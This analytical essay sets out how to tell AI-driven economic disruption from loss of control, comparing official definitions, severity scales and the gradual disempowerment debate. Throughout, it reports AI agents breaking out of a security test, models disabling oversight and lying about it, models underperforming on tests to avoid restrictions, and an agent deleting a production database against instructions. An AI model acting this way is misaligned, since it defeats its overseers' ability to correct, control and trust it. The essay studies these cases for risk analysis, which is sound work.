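# Telling AI-Driven Economic Disruption from Loss of Control: Indicators and Thresholds

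## What economic disruption and loss of control mean

Economic disruption and loss of control are two of the large harms that researchers and governments associate with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They can happen together and can look alike, but they have different causes and call for different responses. Suppose a firm replaces half its staff with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and the agents follow every instruction. Now suppose an agent in a security test breaks into an outside computer system, as OpenAI's agents did at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, but the testers shut this one down before it does much damage. The layoffs are by far the larger economic event, but only the break-in concerns control.

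Governments and regulators can see effects, such as employment falling or an automated market ceasing to function, but they can't observe the cause directly. They have to infer whether people were still directing the systems involved. The appropriate response depends on this, because income support does nothing to contain an agent that nobody can stop, and an emergency shutdown would be inappropriate for lawful layoffs.

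### Economic disruption

Economic disruption means large, fast losses of jobs, income, firms or asset values caused by AI systems that people direct and can stop. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, labour market disruption, as significant changes in job availability, required skills, wages or the nature of work. Unlike economic disruption, this includes changes in skills that leave nobody poorer and excludes bankruptcies and falling share prices.

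Speed belongs in the definition because the same total change does more harm when it comes quickly. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), contrasts gradual AI improvement over several decades, which would affect wages incrementally, with rapid gains in reliability and autonomy, which could bring sudden wage declines and involuntary job changes within ten years. Studies cited there estimate that displaced workers earn 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years, even after they find new work, and link displacement to a 50% to 100% higher risk of death in the first year. Even losses this severe are economic disruption if they meet the last condition in the definition, that people direct the systems and can stop them.

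### Loss of control, active and passive

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody can any longer direct or halt one or more general-purpose AI systems, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary still uses the 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", for the second condition.

The two wordings classify some cases differently. Suppose an AI system schedules a region's electricity, and the engineers know exactly how to switch it off, but doing so would black out the region for a month. Regaining control would be extremely costly, but there is a clear path to it, so only the newer wording counts this as loss of control. The older wording is better for telling economic harm from loss of control, because a test of cost makes the definition of control depend partly on the size of the economic harm. A firm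 that has dismissed everyone who used to do the work would also find it very expensive to remove its agents, but only because it no longer has the staff to replace them. Loss of control therefore means a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. (If nobody could pay the price of regaining control, there is effectively no path, so the extreme cases count under either wording.) Emergency planners have good reason to keep the newer wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole taxonomy of responses on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

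The word "anyone" matters too. The dismissed staff in the opening example have no say over the agents that replaced them, but their former managers do, so the agents are still under human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. On that view, a town whose main employer automates has lost control of its livelihood. This seems to describe the town's loss correctly, but it would also make most severe recessions losses of control, and economic disruption could no longer be told apart from loss of control. The paper itself distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and the working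 definition covers only the first.

Loss of control can be active, where an AI system undermines human oversight (for instance by disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown), or passive, where people stop exercising oversight they could have kept. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the passive route as one in which competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI systems, the decisions become more complex or opaque, and effective intervention eventually becomes impractical.

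Some evidence suggests that people can become less able to check a machine's work. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. The study covers one skill in one setting, which is far from showing that a society could become unable to take back decisions it had handed to AI. Still, passive loss of control is the form most easily confused with economic disruption, since both begin with people handing work to AI systems. Bengio and colleagues' chapter on loss of control covers only the active form, and they discuss some scenarios similar to the passive form under risks to human autonomy.

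### Why "non-autonomous" is a poor dividing line

Economic disruption can no longer be told from loss of control by whether people operate the AI as a tool or it acts autonomously, though that test might have worked a few years ago. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, a judgement that was soon out of date. They also noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

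*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the software detected that its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its own task within a preset policy that allowed inspection, reporting, tool-building and reversible maintenance, and ruled out payments, external publication and destructive changes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), once agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions, people cannot approve each one, and oversight has to move to defined intervention points.

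Calling an agent "autonomous" doesn't help to sort harms into economic disruption and loss of control, whether the word is defined strictly or loosely. The top level of one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) is performing all tasks without oversight or control, and no agent now in operation meets that definition. A loose definition includes even an agent that tidies files overnight.

Three separate properties help distinguish loss of control from economic disruption. Operational autonomy is how long and how widely a system acts without step-by-step human direction. A system shows goal independence when it pursues an aim, or uses a forbidden method, that no one with authority over it set or approved. Correctability is whether people can still stop, change or reverse what the system does.

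Developers largely choose how much operational autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action. The agent in *HERA* (2026), which measures quantum devices in a laboratory, shows that a system can have considerable freedom without any goal independence. In autonomous mode, it writes and runs its own measurement code. But the operator first runs the safety setup and grants autonomy with an agreed phrase. The agent never changes a safety limit, and after a stop it resumes autonomous work only when the operator grants autonomy again.

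Goal independence and correctability also vary separately. Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might keep even a misaligned system, one that pursues unintended objectives, under control. Conversely, drawing on safety engineering, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that hazards can arise even when every AI system in an organisation operates exactly as its developers trained it to. Two values for each of the three properties give eight combinations.

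| Operational autonomy | Goal independence | Correctable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Yes | A coding assistant suggests a line and waits for the programmer to accept it |
| High | No | Yes | The laboratory agent in *HERA* |
| Low | Yes | Yes | A model under test gives worse answers than it could, because good scores would bring restrictions |
| High | Yes | Yes | An agent breaks out of a security test and the testers shut it down |
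| Low | No | No | Officials sign every AI recommendation, but nobody can still judge the recommendations or do without them |
| High | No | No | AI systems run a payment network as specified, and nobody knows how to halt or replace them |
| Low | Yes | No | An advisory system steers the people who approve its advice, and they can no longer detect it |
| High | Yes | No | An agent copies itself to servers that nobody can find or switch off |

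The four uncorrectable cases are hypothetical, and all are losses of control. In two of them the system did what people told it to do, and in one of those a human approves every step. Correctability therefore decides the classification. This fits the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, in which control includes the ability to adjust or halt a system that acts in unwanted ways. Goal independence helps distinguish active from passive loss of control, and it is a warning when it appears in a system that people can still correct. Every outcome in the table can occur with either high or low operational autonomy.

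### Capability and propensity

A capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control would require both, along with a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. They say this opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model poses no immediate danger if it could disable its monitoring but never does, or if it tries but always fails.

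Experiments often mix capability and propensity. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This is good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, because the instruction pushed the models towards the result. Propensity can also affect the results of capability tests. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on these tests when researchers told them that higher scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. A low score may therefore reflect what a model tends to do in tests rather than what it can do.

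### Misuse and malfunction

A diagnosis that considered only economic disruption and loss of control would often be wrong, because misuse and ordinary malfunction are also common explanations. Misuse is harm done by an AI system because a person directed it to do harm. Ordinary malfunction is a system's failure at the task people set, when it is not pursuing some other aim. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control under malfunctions and labour market effects under systemic risks. That grouping suits a survey, but a diagnosis should separate ordinary malfunction from loss of control, since an inaccurate chatbot and an agent that resists shutdown call for quite different measures.

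Misuse can look much like loss of control. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's intentions. The agent is pursuing the aim of an attacker who has no authority over it, but to the user it appears to be pursuing an aim of its own. Misuse can also become loss of control, as when someone releases a system to do harm and later cannot stop it.

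Malfunction is usually easier to recognise. When a chatbot cites a discount for bereaved passengers that does not exist, one of the documented failures that Bengio and colleagues list, nobody suspects a hidden goal. Other cases are harder to classify. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and went to the old location. Someone who saw only the uncollected coin would conclude that the agent had failed to find its way, when it had competently reached a target its trainers never intended. A mere error tends to disappear or change form when conditions change, while a system with a wrong aim will keep finding ways to pursue it. Telling the two apart usually requires varying the conditions, which a single incident seldom allows.

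### Indicators, thresholds and likelihood ratios

An indicator is an observable sign that bears on which explanation is true. A threshold is a value of an indicator at which a classification or a response changes. How much an indicator is worth depends on its likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | explanation A) ÷ P(observation | explanation B)

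Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a blood test comes back positive for 90% of the ill and 9% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 ÷ 9 = 10. The test comes back positive for 90 of the 100 ill people and 891 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has a 90 in 981 chance of being ill, or about 9%, up from 1% before the test. In general, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here gives 1:99 × 10 = 10:99. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence, but someone who tests positive is still probably healthy because the disease is rare.

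Suppose 60% of people with the disease have headaches, and so do 60% of healthy people. The ratio of these rates is 1, so a headache, however painful, doesn't help show whether someone has the disease.

The laboratory can also raise its threshold. If it requires a higher concentration in the blood for a positive result, the test might catch only 60% of the ill but wrongly flag just 1% of the healthy. The ratio of these two rates rises to 60, and a positive result now means about a 38% chance of illness, but 40 of the 100 ill people get a negative result. Every threshold trades false alarms against missed cases. The right threshold for AI is unclear. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess at what point models would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation.

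Because there are four possible explanations, one observation can have a different ratio for each pair. An agent entering a system that its operator had placed off limits is much more probable under active loss of control than under economic disruption, where the agents do as their operators direct. The same intrusion is far less useful for telling loss of control from misuse, since a person might have ordered it, and the record of instructions is better evidence for that distinction. Longer unsupervised operation may have a ratio quite close to 1 between economic disruption and loss of control, because it makes both more likely. The 2025 edition expects agents that chain tasks together to affect workers more than closely supervised systems do, because they can automate whole workflows, and Bengio and colleagues think that loss of control would probably require extended autonomous operation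 too. Mass layoffs could be similarly weak evidence, since they might accompany passive loss of control as readily as well-directed automation.

Large and alarming numbers can therefore be much weaker evidence than a single line in an agent's log. For each kind of observation, from payroll data to safety tests, we need to ask whether its likelihood ratio is far from 1, and for which pair of explanations.

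## Where definitions and severity scales draw the line

In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, although people had told it not to change anything. Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the deletion counts as loss of control under a literal reading of the European Union's definition, but not under the one in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control easily.

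### Official definitions and the deleted database

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models describes loss of control as the risks that arise when people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the rest of the passage, which Barrett and colleagues quote, these risks may come from misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and several other sources. The word "may" means that a case can qualify without any of these.

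The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines loss of control much more broadly. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour would qualify as such a scenario. These include acting contrary to instructions, deviating from operators' rules, operating beyond the intended scope, and subverting oversight or shutdown.

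The most recent of these definitions comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as people being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system.

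| Definition | What it requires | The deleted database | Mass layoffs by firms whose agents obey them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Counts if unreliable direction is enough | Don't count |
| U.S. Senate bill | Any one of seven behaviours, such as acting against instructions | Counts | Don't count, though the bill lists harm to labour markets separately |
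| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | Probably doesn't count | Don't count |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 wording | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Doesn't count | Don't count |

What the EU and UN definitions cover depends largely on how we read the word "or". Someone who cannot read, write or speak can do none of the three. If we read the definitions the same way, people have lost control only when they can neither direct, change, constrain nor stop the system. The deleted database then falls outside both definitions, because people could still stop the agent. Stix and colleagues think the EU definition, read literally, requires only that people lose the ability to direct a system reliably, which would include the deletion and even a model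 that cheats on a test.

The UN panel seems to use the stricter reading, judging by how it describes the Hugging Face break-in. In that incident, agents got around network restrictions and compromised systems at two companies, which is much worse than deleting a database. Yet the panel presents it as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, and doesn't say that control had already been lost.

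Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include cases like the deletion, for two reasons. First, the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A single deleted database does neither, so this reading of the Code seems right to me. Second, they found no concrete scenario in the AI literature that describes so small an event. This reason is weaker, because they chose works on the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to cover minor failures in current products. The deletion can still matter under the Code, since developers have to assess the risk of loss of control. An agent ignoring a plain instruction is some evidence about that risk, even if the event is too small to be an instance of it.

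It's harder to narrow the Senate bill in this way. Only the last of its seven clauses mentions serious harm, covering a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The other six set no minimum severity. Read literally, they cover a customer-service chatbot that uses an emoji after its operator has forbidden them. That reading would undermine the bill's testing programme, which is supposed to collect data on how likely adverse incidents are for each advanced system. Over a year of ordinary use, the probability of at least one such lapse is close to 100% for every system, so the figure wouldn't help identify which systems are dangerous.

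The bill handles economic harm better, separating it from loss of control in a clause that covers "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The "and" is awkward because a strict reader could require damage to all three, which would exclude mass layoffs that left civil liberties intact.

None of the four definitions treats layoffs as a loss of control when the firm's AI agents are obedient. The definitions are fairly consistent about where economic disruption ends, but they differ on how serious a failure of obedience has to be to count as a loss of control. This affects any statistic that uses the term. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times reported a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total. The total would presumably be close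 to zero if it included only incidents that left people with no clear path to regaining control.

### A severity scale in dollars

Stix and colleagues also looked at how other industries use "loss of control" and found no settled meaning there either. For a car, it can mean a skid off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. So they turned to the scenarios that AI researchers describe, and asked how bad an event has to be before researchers treat it as a loss of control.

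They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it gave a detailed story of the events leading to an outcome, or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause it. Most of the works never use the phrase "loss of control", so they compared each scenario with four definitions (the three in the table other than the UN panel's, plus the one in the 2025 Singapore Consensus) and kept it if any of them could reasonably cover it. This left 40 scenarios.

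Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the outcome's cost. They used an existing estimate for the same kind of event in six cases and made a rough calculation in the other six. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, human manipulation and economic disruption. These categories describe outcomes, so "economic disruption" here is a result of losing control. The working definition of economic disruption is narrower, because it requires AI systems that people direct and can stop.

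The researchers rate scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the harmful process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up.

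They use economic cost as a stand-in for both axes. Disasters that harm more people tend to cost more, and so do blackouts, heatwaves and recessions that last longer. Their formula turns the cost into a score:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the figure assigned to the extinction scenarios, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in loss adds about 6.8 points. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so most of them would score near zero on a linear scale.

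The score helps to sort events into three grades:

- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, and Stix and colleagues don't consider a Deviation to be a loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this grade. In one of them an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take it offline.
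- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The four extinction scenarios make up this grade.

The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the 2011 US Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which officials classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The threshold's score is 100 × log10(1.4 × 10^9) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14), or about 62, which matches the value on the researchers' graph.

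The arithmetic is correct, but the choice of threshold is fairly arbitrary. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, which gives it a score of 71, and nothing scores between 62 and 71. A threshold of $20 billion would therefore have sorted the scenarios the same way. The 2011 assessment also set a lower figure, $100 million, for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would have put the line at 54. Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure available, and they say none of their boundaries is exact.

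### What the dollar score leaves out

Suppose firms replace 5 million workers with AI agents, and each worker loses $50,000 a year for two years. The agents do exactly what the firms tell them, and every firm could switch its agents off tomorrow. The lost income totals $500 billion. Since log10(5 × 10^11) is about 11.699, the score is about 79, well above the threshold of 62 and near the middle of the Bounded range. The dollar loss is about 360 times that of a national-level event, even though nobody has lost control of an AI system.

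Stix and colleagues wouldn't make this mistake, because they checked each scenario against the definitions before estimating its cost. But the score can't replace that check, because it only measures how bad an event is. A minister told only that an AI event scored 79 wouldn't know whether to call the labour department or the people who run the data centres.

It is just as easy to construct an example of the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent copies itself to servers that nobody can find and does $10 million of damage from there. The event scores 47, which makes it a Deviation, the grade for events that are easy to contain, even though nobody can contain it.

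Persistence is supposed to pick up cases of this kind, but it doesn't because Stix and colleagues use one dollar estimate for both axes. They do this because the scenarios rarely include much detail about how long the harm would take to interrupt. Every scenario therefore gets the same score for severity and persistence, and the two-dimensional graph contains no more information than a ranked list. The researchers disclose this and accept that the two measures can differ in general, but they think the measures are roughly equivalent for the scenarios on their graph. That's plausible for those 12, in which the damage is both enormous and hard to stop, but not for a large shock that people can stop or a small escape that they can't. These are the cases that matter for telling economic disruption from loss of control.

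I think splitting persistence into how long the harm lasts and how hard the AI system is to stop would help more than finding a better estimate of cost. In the labour shock, the firms can stop the agents in a day, but stopping them doesn't restore the workers' careers. Only the difficulty of stopping the system bears on control, and we could measure it directly, for instance as the time between the order to shut down and when the last copy stops running.

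Stix and colleagues mention other limits. Extinction may be over-represented among the 12 because its cost is unusually easy to estimate. Some scenarios were too uncertain for a single estimate to mean much, and the researchers assumed the United States where a text didn't give a location. They suggest that measures of health or wellbeing might be better than money. Such measures would probably improve the severity axis, but they wouldn't show who was in control.

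The researchers' most important omission is human disempowerment, which they exclude because it is so uncertain. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their labour and decisions, is therefore missing from the graph. The researchers do warn that loss of control could be a "creeping problem", in which it's hard to say when control was lost and the damage has yet to appear. A scale based on damage already done would give such a process a low score for most of its course.

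### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues start from what a person or group needs in order to be in control, rather than from what an AI system does. Their definition, the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working control loop, meaning that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do, and intervene.
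- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole, and must not conflict too much with each other.

People can lose control if any of the four fails. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. If the business with the deleted database has a backup, its developers have lost control of a project for a day or so, but its managers are still in control of the business. In the $500 billion labour shock, workers lose control of their livelihoods while employers keep control of their firms.

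In that shock, a government might want to keep unemployment low and have the legal power to act, but still fail because its employment figures arrive months late. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways sensing can fail. Or the figures might arrive on time, but the government might not have the money or staff to help 5 million people, which would be a lack of requisite variety. These failures need different remedies, and a single label such as "economic disruption" doesn't distinguish them.

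The deletion and the labour shock are both losses of control for somebody, just as a town loses control when its main employer automates. Chin and colleagues accept this and write that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Their framework is more useful for explaining how a particular group lost control of something than for deciding whether an AI system is out of control.

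### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Barrett and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from industries where accidents can kill people. In STPA, a system is safe when the whole of it, including its people, software and procedures, stays within set limits called safety constraints. A breach of these limits means that control has failed somewhere in the system.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Then they map the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what carries them out, and what information comes back. Next they look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Finally, they look for reasons someone or something might issue such a command or fail to stop it.

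In the database case, the loss is the business's records, the hazard is an agent with permission to delete live data when it should be changing nothing, and the unsafe command is the deletion. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy, or there may have been no technical lock to enforce the instruction not to change anything. An alert may also have reached the developers too late. I don't know which of these happened, if any, but an analyst could guard against all of them without deciding whether the agent had a goal of its own.

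Under this approach, the deletion counts as a loss of control if one of the constraints was to leave the data alone. Whether a labour shock counts also depends on the constraints. Barrett and colleagues include economic collapse among the losses that analysts might want to prevent, so a ministry could in principle set a limit on monthly job losses and call any breach a loss of control. But that would be a loss of control over the labour market, and the AI systems might be working perfectly.

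The framework so far covers only simple arrangements in which a system is already operating. Barrett and colleagues say they haven't fully addressed systems with multiple AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or systems with no single controller. This excludes the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents, and a labour market, which has no single controller. They don't try to address alignment, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI with human-level or greater abilities.

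### Malfunctions with no goal behind them

If a software bug locks a grid operator out of its own control system and nobody can find a way back in, Stix and colleagues would allow this to count as loss of control, even without a hidden aim or deception. They name two possible triggers, misalignment and what they call "pure malfunctions". They expect pure malfunctions to remain possible even if researchers solve the alignment problem, because it's difficult to guarantee in advance that none will occur.

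The UN panel's definition doesn't mention goals, but its explanation of the Hugging Face break-in relies on them. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says in the press release that people could lose control when an AI system has a misaligned goal, is able to pursue it, and operates in an environment that doesn't prevent it. The panel has a good reason for treating goals separately. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that developers can often reduce random mistakes by making a system more competent. If a system pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, more competence can make the problem worse.

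Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the break-in mainly as a failure of model alignment, while they see it as a company's failure of oversight. They worry that talk of "loss of control" makes corporate misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary liability. They have a point about liability, because a company that leaves its test environment insecure is responsible for what gets out, whether the agent left by accident or on purpose. But the panel does say in its press release that the immediate lesson is about neglect of basic cybersecurity. And a company can be negligent while agents also pursue a goal nobody gave them, so evidence of negligence isn't evidence against such a goal.

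I think a pure malfunction should count if it leaves people with no clear path to regaining control. The locked-out grid operator has the same immediate problem whether the cause is a bug or a scheming AI system. Operators can also usually find out quickly whether a shutdown command works, while establishing whether an agent was pursuing a goal takes much longer. As The Indian Express reported in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, outside investigators published their review of the break-in in August, about a month after the break-in was reported. If the definition required a goal, responders would have to wait for a review like that before they could classify the emergency.

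I doubt many software bugs would qualify as loss of control under this definition, because bugs don't copy themselves to hidden servers or learn to imitate their operators, and people can nearly always find a way to switch the faulty system off. The exceptions are likely to be bugs in systems that nobody can do without or knows how to restart. The deleted database falls far short of qualifying, whatever was happening inside the agent.

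## The argument that economic displacement can become loss of control

Separating economic disruption from loss of control assumes that people still control obedient AI systems that take their jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose that control without any system disobeying. If they are right, mass replacement of workers could be an early stage of losing control, and a government that treated it only as an employment problem would miss the more serious danger.

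### How people could lose influence while every system obeys

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that institutions serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They put more weight on the fact that institutions can't run without people. Firms have to pay workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

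AI could remove the need for human labor and cooperation. If AI systems do most of the work, people earn less in wages and have less power as consumers. If governments collect most of their revenue from AI profits, they have less reason to keep citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. An automated security force would also be less likely than a human one to refuse an order to put down a protest.

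Anyone who limits their use of AI is then at a competitive disadvantage. If one firm has people check every decision its AI agents make and a rival checks none, the rival works faster and charges less. The careful firm has to relax its checks or lose customers. Governments face the same pressure from military and economic rivals. People may also stop training for a job once they expect AI to take it, so the skill can start to disappear before the job is automated.

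Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, would shift the problem elsewhere. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. A country that tried to put people back in charge of its firms and ministries would also fall behind countries that didn't, which is one reason the process could become effectively irreversible.

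A whole society can undergo passive loss of control even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked at every step.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They also describe a milder one, relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, perhaps by owning shares or receiving a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. The milder outcome is harder to detect because GDP would be growing and nobody would be going hungry, so the usual signs of economic disruption might be missing.

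### Whether owners, voters and leaders would keep their power

The argument is much better at explaining why ordinary workers would lose influence than why everybody would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes, makes this objection in the most detail. Somebody has to own the AI systems. If the systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Inequality could be extreme, but people would still hold power.

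Kulveit replied to the notes that both remedies depend heavily on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the tax. The notes' author asked why this would be new, since property has always depended on the state. The difference seems to be that workers whose savings are seized can still earn a wage, while people who live entirely on dividends would be left with no income.

Kulveit also doubts that collecting money in someone's name gives that person much say over it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend the revenue. Another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II was overthrown. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of power being lost unnoticed, though it shows that legal authority can outlast real power.

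*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that obedient AI could strengthen oversight. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask a truthful assistant where their policies were heading, and they are few enough to agree on a change of course. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Each leader who took that deal would pressure the others to do the same. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

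The notes also try to build the strongest case for the other side, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings, and eventually the companies believe their own reassurances. The author found this case more convincing than expected. The notes still put the chance of everyone losing power, if developers have solved alignment, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That figure is a guess that nobody has a good way of checking.

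Concentration of power in a few people's hands is not loss of human control under the working definition, because a president who commands an automated army still controls it. Such a concentration would be a political disaster, but the remedies would include courts, elections and limits on executive power.

Kulveit replies that government AI systems would probably serve the institution rather than the person leading it. If they served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. If they served the institution, officials could end up approving whatever the systems recommended. The notes' author asked why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. Much of the disagreement depends on that question, which is partly empirical because we can test whether officials still understand what their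 systems do and whether their instructions still have any effect.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would organise and resist, and that the conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the process. This criticism is fair for the years when most people still have jobs and votes, which Kulveit and colleagues say little about. They do argue that strikes lose their force when AI can replace the strikers, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow. Both arguments apply mainly to the later stages, so resistance has its best chance early on.

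A slow process also gives people time to respond, but only if somebody is watching for it, and AI companies mostly aren't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) says the companies' capability assessments are usually based on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, and treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk.

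### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Most of the direct evidence on the passive route concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They used a privacy-preserving tool to rate whether each conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, leave a moral judgement to Claude, or let Claude make a decision that depended on the user's own values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, appeared to send its words with little or no change, and returned for the next message, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges.

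Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or under 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

The researchers also found that, among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the kinds of people who submit feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

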